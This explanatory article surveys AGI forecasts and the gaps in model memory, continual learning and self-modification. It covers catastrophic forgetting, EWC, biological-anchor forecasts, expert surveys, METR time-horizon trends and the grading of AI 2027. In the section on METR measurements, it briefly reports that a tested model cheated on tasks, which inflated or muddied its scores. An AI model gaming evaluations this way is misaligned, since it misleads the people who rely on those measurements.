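# How far away artificial general intelligence is: memory, continual learning and self-modification in the forecasts

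## What AGI means and what a model keeps after a conversation ends

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches a capable person across the full range of mental tasks, including reasoning, writing, planning and learning an unfamiliar job. Current systems already outperform specialists at some of these tasks but fail at others that a junior office worker masters within weeks. Forecasting when AGI will arrive therefore requires judging what is still missing. Three possible gaps come up repeatedly: models keep little from one session to the next, do not go on learning after release, and do only part of the work of improving themselves. Experts disagree about how much each gap matters, and their dates for AGI differ by a decade or more.

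Two guests of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrate the range of forecasts in late 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects superintelligence in 2027, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives even odds of full automation by 2040. Their views are closer than these dates suggest. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI becomes more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Part of the thirteen-year difference arises because the dates are for different events, since full automation usually includes physical jobs as well.

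Some forecasts do not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, whose latest list of predictions ends with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Benaich grades the predictions a year later, and he scored the previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could grade "AGI 2027" without a definition.

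### What the forecasts aim at

One common target is the mind of an educated person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and scores ten groups of abilities drawn from human intelligence tests. One of the ten is storing new information from recent experience, so a forecast that uses this definition has to account for memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, argues that under this definition an AI has to match the adult in all ten groups, and that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested fail because their abilities are so uneven.

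A stricter definition of AGI requires AI to do all white-collar work as well as the best professionals. The AI Futures Project calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for a milestone that sounds similar. According to Lee, the institute's panel was forecasting AI that beats the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

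Wording explains little of that difference. Some of it may come from timing, since the panel answered in April and May 2026 and Lifland and colleagues wrote in November, after new evidence about the pace of AI research. The questions also differed, because the institute asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, and that agreement can come some time after AGI does. The rest seems to be real disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked, notes that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

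Forecasts of when AI will be able to do all economically useful work give the latest dates, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers two versions of the question. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, defines as AI that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" without help. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore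 adoption, so slow adoption by employers should not explain the 69-year gap. The occupations group was also asked to date the automation of four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have led them to give later dates.

Forecasters also differ over which stage they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from wide deployment and from measurable change in society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, but software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Mowshowitz (2026),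 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds other events that people mean when they talk about AI timelines, such as the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

Two other targets directly concern learning and self-improvement. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most definitions of AGI as inconsistent or unmeasurable and proposes a target that measures only learning, specifically how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. Such a system could arrive before AGI because it needs to excel in only one field.

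### Training, use and the end of a session

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, run text through the model, and compare its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The penalty is about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens.

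Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google points out in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that good predictions require grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so this training is less narrow than it sounds. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm again changes the weights, making rewarded actions more likely.

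A model's weights normally stop changing when it is released. In use, the model reads its context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. It produces a token, adds it to the window and reads again. The output depends on the weights and the context, but only the context changes during a session. This still allows a kind of learning, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given three invoices coded in a firm's house style will often code the fourth correctly.

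When the session ends, the software clears the window. The next session starts from the same weights and whatever standing instructions the developer supplies. The company may keep a transcript on its servers, but it doesn't affect the model's answers unless someone loads it back into the window. The session can change the weights only if the developer trains a later version on such records. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" because the model has to relearn its context in every interaction.

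### One correction, three abilities

Suppose a shop manager uses an assistant of this kind to draft a daily sales report. On Monday the assistant counts returned goods as sales. The manager corrects it, and the totals are right for the rest of the session because the correction is in the context window. On Tuesday the manager opens a new session, and the assistant counts returns as sales again.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommends thinking of an agent, an AI that carries out tasks on its own, as "almost like an employee or an intern" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). People expect better from a new colleague than from a model. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025 that the model of the day could rewrite his automatically generated transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because he couldn't get the model to improve over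 time and learn his preferences.

Persistence, which means keeping information, goals and skills from one session to the next, would prevent Tuesday's mistake. Its simplest form is external memory. The software saves a note that says "subtract returns before totalling sales" and loads it into the context window on Tuesday morning, without changing the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues' tests include this ability to tie a correction to a particular setting and apply it unprompted over time.

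Continual learning goes further, because the model must gain knowledge and skill from experience after release without losing old abilities. An assistant that mastered sales reports but could no longer write a polite letter would not qualify. The knowledge involved is like that of a good employee who, after three months, avoids mistakes that nobody has pointed out. She notices that a batch of cancelled orders resembles returns and leaves them out of the total. Much of what she has learned is judgement that her manager could not have written down as rules. The obvious way for a model to learn like this is to change its weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the weights as experience comes in. Whether a big enough store of notes could work as well is disputed.

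A system modifies itself when it, rather than its engineers, makes the change. The shop's assistant might rewrite its own program to block any report that includes returns, write practice examples and retrain its own weights on them, or improve the process that will train its successor. Self-modification is distinct from continual learning. If engineers retrain the assistant every night on the day's corrections, it learns continually without modifying itself. If it rewrites its own code, it has modified itself even if the shop reinstalls the original the next day and the change is lost. Hendrycks and colleagues treat memory as part of AGI and self-improvement as something separate. They use "Recursive AI" for a system that carries out all of AI research and development without people, and allow that it could come before or after AGI.

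### When a missing ability should change the date

Forecasters cannot simply count gaps and add years. A missing ability delays AGI, by whatever definition, only if the target requires the ability, no workaround supplies the same useful result, and the gap will take longer to close than the other obstacles. As a rule for dates:

*arrival = the latest of (other obstacles cleared, gap 1 closed or bypassed, gap 2 closed or bypassed, and so on)*

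The list should include only abilities that AGI requires. In 2025 Patel argued that continual learning is both necessary and unsolved, according to the reply *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. That is a good reason to look for a delay, but showing that continual learning will cause one also requires ruling out workarounds and other obstacles that would take longer to overcome.

Whether AI needs to learn continually depends on what it is meant to do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) gives the example of GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He still thinks the lack of basic learning abilities makes models less productive at ordinary jobs, but he thinks it matters less in AI research, where a program can check many results automatically. If AI can automate that research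 first, the research may then produce systems that learn as people do. This is how Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, can expect AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, even though models still lack these learning abilities today.

Whether a workaround is good enough depends on the task. One line of notes is plenty for the Monday correction, but probably not for the employee's three months of judgement. Developers can get some of the benefit of memory by putting months of documents into a long context window. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails for tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

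People who forecast later dates commonly argue that even a superhuman AI researcher may have to wait for data from fields outside AI research, as Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. If collecting that data takes until 2035, solving memory in 2029 rather than 2033 would not change the arrival date.

A long list of missing abilities is strong evidence that AGI is far off only if the abilities are separate problems. For illustration, three necessary abilities might each have a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. If they are independent, the chance of having all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If a single advance would deliver all of them or none, the chance is 60%. Adding three more such abilities cuts the independent figure to under 5% but leaves the other at 60%. Kokotajlo thinks the problems are largely not separate. He told Patel that many current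 limitations, including how much data models need in order to learn, will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is automated.

If each gap that stays open has an independent 50% chance of a workaround, the chance that a given gap is closed or worked around rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. The chance for all three rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, more than double the original 22%. If the gaps all depend on one shared advance, the same workarounds raise the chance only from 60% to 65%, because all three must succeed when that advance fails.

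The 51% is still not the chance of AGI by 2030, since other obstacles remain. If there is a 90% chance of overcoming those obstacles by then, independently of the three gaps, the overall chance of AGI is 46%. News that engineers had closed all three gaps would raise it to 90%. If the chance of overcoming the other obstacles is only 10%, the same news would raise the forecast from 5% to 10%.

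## Before 2025: networks that forget, and forecasts based on computing power

Continual learning has the longest history of the three gaps. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a small neural network forgot the sums it had learned when they taught it new ones. French (1999) describes the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first learned the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. McCloskey and Cohen then trained it only on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice, and to 1% after ten. By the fifteenth round it got none of them right.

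People forget too, but gradually. In an earlier experiment, volunteers memorised pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and they forgot the first adjectives only slowly. Researchers call the sudden loss in networks catastrophic forgetting.

### Why new training erases old skills

Networks forget because they store everything they learn in the same weights. For example, suppose a model has one shared weight, *w*, and one spare weight, *v*. It takes two inputs and outputs *w* times the first plus *v* times the second. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 2. Training sets *w* to 2 and leaves *v* at 0, since *v* has no effect on the answer.

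In task B the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 5. The model outputs 2, which is 3 too low. Raising either weight reduces the error equally fast, so the training algorithm raises both by the same amount and stops at *w* = 3.5 and *v* = 1.5. The model now gets task B right, but on task A it outputs 3.5 instead of 2. Setting *w* to 2 and *v* to 3 would have solved both tasks, but the algorithm did not favor that solution because the penalty it was reducing depended only on task B.

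Mixing examples of both tasks during training would have fixed this, since both errors reach zero only when *w* = 2 and *v* = 3. But someone has to keep the old examples and train the model on them again every time it learns something new.

French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of the stability–plasticity problem, which is how to build a system that can respond to new input without being disrupted by it. A network with frozen weights, for example, is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Many early remedies made the network use different units (its artificial neurons) for different patterns. This reduced forgetting, but the networks often coped worse with unfamiliar examples, because sharing weights lets a network apply what it learned from one case to another. Another early finding was that, in fields with a lot of regular structure, a network first trained on a random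 sample of the material no longer suffered catastrophic forgetting when it learned more. This finding looks more relevant today because language models get a very broad training of this kind, though they can still lose abilities when developers train them further.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). EWC slows learning in the weights that earlier tasks depend on. They took the idea from research on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its brain cells grow and stay enlarged for months, and the mouse loses the skill if experimenters erase them.

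While the network learns task B, EWC minimises this quantity:

*total loss = loss on B + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²*

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight number *i*, and *aᵢ* is its value at the end of task A. *Fᵢ* measures the weight's importance to task A, meaning how steeply the loss on A rises when the weight moves. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and Σᵢ adds up the penalties for all the weights. The effect is like tying each weight to its old value with a spring that is stiff for important weights and slack for the rest.

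In the two-weight model, *F* is 2 for *w* and 0 for *v*. The penalty now applies only to moving *w*, so training ends at *w* = 2 and *v* = 3, with both tasks solved. With an equal penalty on both weights, (*w* − 2)² + *v*², training would stop at *w* = 3 and *v* = 1, and the model would get both tasks wrong.

The formula comes from probability theory. After training on A, some values of the weights are more plausible than others, and learning B can start from those plausibilities. Calculating them exactly is impossible for a large network, so EWC approximates them with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on *aᵢ* and narrower where *Fᵢ* is larger.

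Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffle of the pixels for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Holding every weight equally close to its old value protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long sequence of tasks, and its error rate grew only modestly.

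A harder test used sets of ten Atari games, which a single network played in turn. The researchers scored each game relative to human play and capped each score at 1, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the network never learned more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned many games but still scored less than ten separate networks would have.

The shortfall probably came from the importance estimates. When the researchers altered weights that *F* marked as irrelevant to a game, the score still fell. EWC also needs a signal when one task ends and another begins, because it calculates importance at each switch. In the Atari tests, an extra module identified the game on the screen, but a shop assistant's work doesn't divide as clearly into separate tasks.

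Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiments and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, but found that it made the network slightly less efficient at learning new tasks. In a network of fixed size, every protected task leaves less capacity for learning the next one. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review published more than seven years after EWC, still concluded that deep networks "almost completely lack this ability to learn continually".

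### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) showed that this happens with standard training methods. Its coauthors include Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who later became a prominent critic of language models.

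The researchers turned ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images. They then tested it on 200 other images and moved on to a new pair. Because the tasks stayed equally hard on average, falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning. It got up to 88% of test images right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple one-layer network, or worse, at every learning speed shown.

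In a second test, the network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time. At first its earlier training made it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but by the end it was 5% less accurate. A third test used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though its surroundings had not changed.

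Inside the networks, many units had gone almost permanently silent or had become near copies of each other. The remedy of Dohare and colleagues, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the units that contribute least. It tracks each unit's usefulness with a running average:

*new usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights*

Every so often the algorithm picks the least useful unit in a layer. It gives that unit random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes those outgoing weights. Since a new unit starts with a usefulness of zero, the algorithm exempts it from replacement for a set number of updates. In the 100-object test, replacing only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 was enough to prevent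 the loss of plasticity.

Continual backpropagation doesn't solve forgetting. In the 100-object test, the network kept practising on the old objects, and in the ImageNet test, the researchers scored it only on the current pair. They didn't test language models, because a systematic study would have needed many training runs that cost millions of dollars each. In a cheaper experiment with digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, though even the largest lost some. The result is strong evidence that standard methods fail over thousands of tasks, but weaker evidence about a very large model that has to learn a few dozen new jobs.

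AI companies had a workaround. Dohare and colleagues note that the usual way to add a substantial amount of new data was to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on all the data, old and new. This keeps a model's general knowledge up to date, but it's far too expensive to do for each customer's corrections.

### Dates from the brain's computing power

The most influential AGI forecast of the period was based mainly on computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra forecast when someone would be able to afford the computation needed to train such a system.

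Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more either way. Cotra then estimated how much computation training would take, using several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was a human childhood and youth, about a billion seconds (32 years), which at 10¹⁵ operations per second comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all of evolution since the first nervous systems, at around 10⁴¹ operations.

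Cotra gave most weight to anchors in between. For these, she assumed a network that uses about as much computation per second as a brain, and estimated the amount of training data from trends in machine learning. The result depended heavily on the "horizon", how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network was an improvement. A second or so is enough for predicting the next word, but running a long project might require months of experience, and training would need correspondingly more computation.

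To convert operations into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of national output.

If a training run requires 10³⁴ operations, near the middle of Cotra's range, it would have cost 10¹⁷ dollars in 2020, when a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations. That is about a thousand times the annual output of the world economy. If cheaper hardware and better algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, it falls to about $400 billion by 2042. Spending that doubles every two years from 2025 reaches that amount at about the same time, so the forecast date is 2042.

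After weighing all the anchors, Cotra put even odds on transformative AI by around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved that date to about 2040.

This model had no separate term for memory or continual learning. The closest was the horizon, since a system that must learn a job over months may need longer training episodes. If that meant training needed a hundred times more computation, the date in the example would move from 2042 to about 2050. A missing ability could therefore add years to the forecast only by increasing the computation needed for training. If continual learning required an idea nobody had yet thought of, the calculation could not date it. Cotra did, however, set aside a probability of about a tenth that none of the anchors would be enough. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more broadly in 2021 that the brain's use of computation reveals little about how much a machine with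 a quite different design would need.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys avoided such assumptions by asking experts for dates. In a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013, the typical respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts later ran larger surveys. It asked some researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability of reaching it by a given year. The combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

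The surveys included questions about causes of progress, such as cheaper computation, larger datasets and better algorithms, but they did not tie the timing of AGI to memory or continual learning. Researchers gave a date for AGI whether they thought continual learning was 20 years away or unnecessary.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, mostly early in their AI careers, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts date for a nearly identical definition. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys can over-represent optimists about the field, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI by which to judge them.

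The newest comparable survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, had a median of 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. But these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. If the answers are combined into a single forecast that includes the other 20%, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

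The same panel has underestimated progress on at least one narrower question. In 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. This miss is weak evidence that 2050 is too late, because it concerns a single programming benchmark.

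Some recent studies ask experts what current AI systems lack. A panel of 24 researchers convened by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, reported in March 2025 that current systems cannot learn continuously and lack a human-like memory for events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In the accompanying survey of 475 people, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The question was whether scaling would work, so the answers don't imply a date for AGI. The UK's AI Security Institute interviewed experts about what stands in the way of automating most mental work. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by its researchers Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, lists insufficient adaptability, unreliability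 and a shortage of original insights among the main limitations as of September 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has come closest to connecting AI's cognitive limitations with dates for AGI. In the survey behind LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which ran in August and September 2025, panellists predicted how many of the experts would still regard each of several limitations as serious at the end of 2030. Their answers show which limitations they expected to last, but not which they expected to delay AGI. The 2026 survey asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's published highlights don't estimate how many years any one obstacle would add.

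## From March 2025: forecasts based on the length of tasks AI can finish

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a measure of AI ability that forecasters could extrapolate directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rated tasks by how long skilled people need to finish them, then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the AI can manage, not how long it works alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

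### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

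METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so it estimated how long those would take.

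Each model attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results:

*chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

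METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

These percentages are averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a two-hour job, the kind of work is often a better guide to whether GPT-5 will succeed than the length.

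### From two seconds to a working week

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, across the leading models, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate but was four to six times shorter.

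Progress then sped up, though it is unclear by how much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time from 2023 onwards was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. From 2024 onwards, it was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. Part of the difference came from the choice of tasks, because the new set made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

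Equal ratios of human time may not be equally large steps for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty climbs after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in their time horizons in those years probably overstates their progress. The easier range does not explain the fast growth since then.

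By early 2026, few of the test tasks were still hard for the best models. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was more than double the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take it literally but still considered the January forecast much too conservative.

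In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating made measurement harder still in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

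In November, METR added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, had found the same pace but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. The November figures show no slowdown so far.

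The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias that remains untested.

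### From a working week to a working year

Turning the trend into a date takes one line of arithmetic:

*months to go = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)*

To reach a working year of 2,000 hours from 16 hours, the limit of METR's older tasks, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. That is 28 months if each doubling takes four months, and 49 months if each takes seven. Starting from a 40-hour week, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings. If it is at 40 hours in November 2026, it would reach a working year in the summer of 2028 if doublings keep taking 3.6 months, in about October 2028 if they take four months, and in early 2030 if they take seven.

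The forecast date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than a week, the date is four or five months later at the current pace. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about eight months, assuming the usual fivefold gap between the two horizons. A return to the seven-month doubling time would add about 20 months.

The doublings may also keep getting faster. Suppose the next one takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 5.6 doublings then take 18 months instead of 23, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40. Kwa and colleagues note that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. A person who can run a two-year project can usually run a four-year one, so at some point longer tasks may stop being meaningfully harder.

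Kwa and colleagues extrapolated only to a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster growth since 2024 continued. A 40-hour horizon in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, in line with their faster-growth estimate. The estimate covers only software tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

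### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It starts in 2025, and in it coding is fully automated early in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. A forecasting model behind it extrapolated METR's horizon to the level needed for a "superhuman coder", with growth that could speed up. Some of its authors expected slower progress than the scenario describes. Eli Lifland, one of them, thought there was an even chance of a superhuman coder by 2030, while the model's median was December 2028.

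After GPT-5's release, a commenter on the forum thread about its results called the 25-minute figure strong evidence against AI 2027, whose published graph showed an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the graph's curve did not match their model. By early 2026, the 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace of the published curve and 104% of the pace of a central run of the model.

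Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the other predictions by dividing actual progress by predicted progress. Overall, the measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors had come to think their starting estimate was too high.

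Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions held up. For example, AI assistants for everyday chores struggled to find users in 2025, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers.

The 65% comes from averaging over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The authors graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. By July 2026, later data had raised their overall estimate to about 75%. By August they judged the scenario's section on mid-2026 to be less accurate than the earlier ones, because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort as predicted. The grades so far cover only the ordinary part of the scenario. Its boldest claim, that fully automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year, is still untested.

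### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its original calculation with the AI Futures Model. The model mainly forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. It tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles.

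Forecasters estimate how the time horizon rises with effective compute, then choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Together these give the effective compute required. The model then simulates how quickly companies reach that level, allowing for slower growth in hardware and research staff and for help from AI. If AI speeds up research, algorithms improve faster and produce better AI sooner, a feedback loop that a straight-line extrapolation leaves out.

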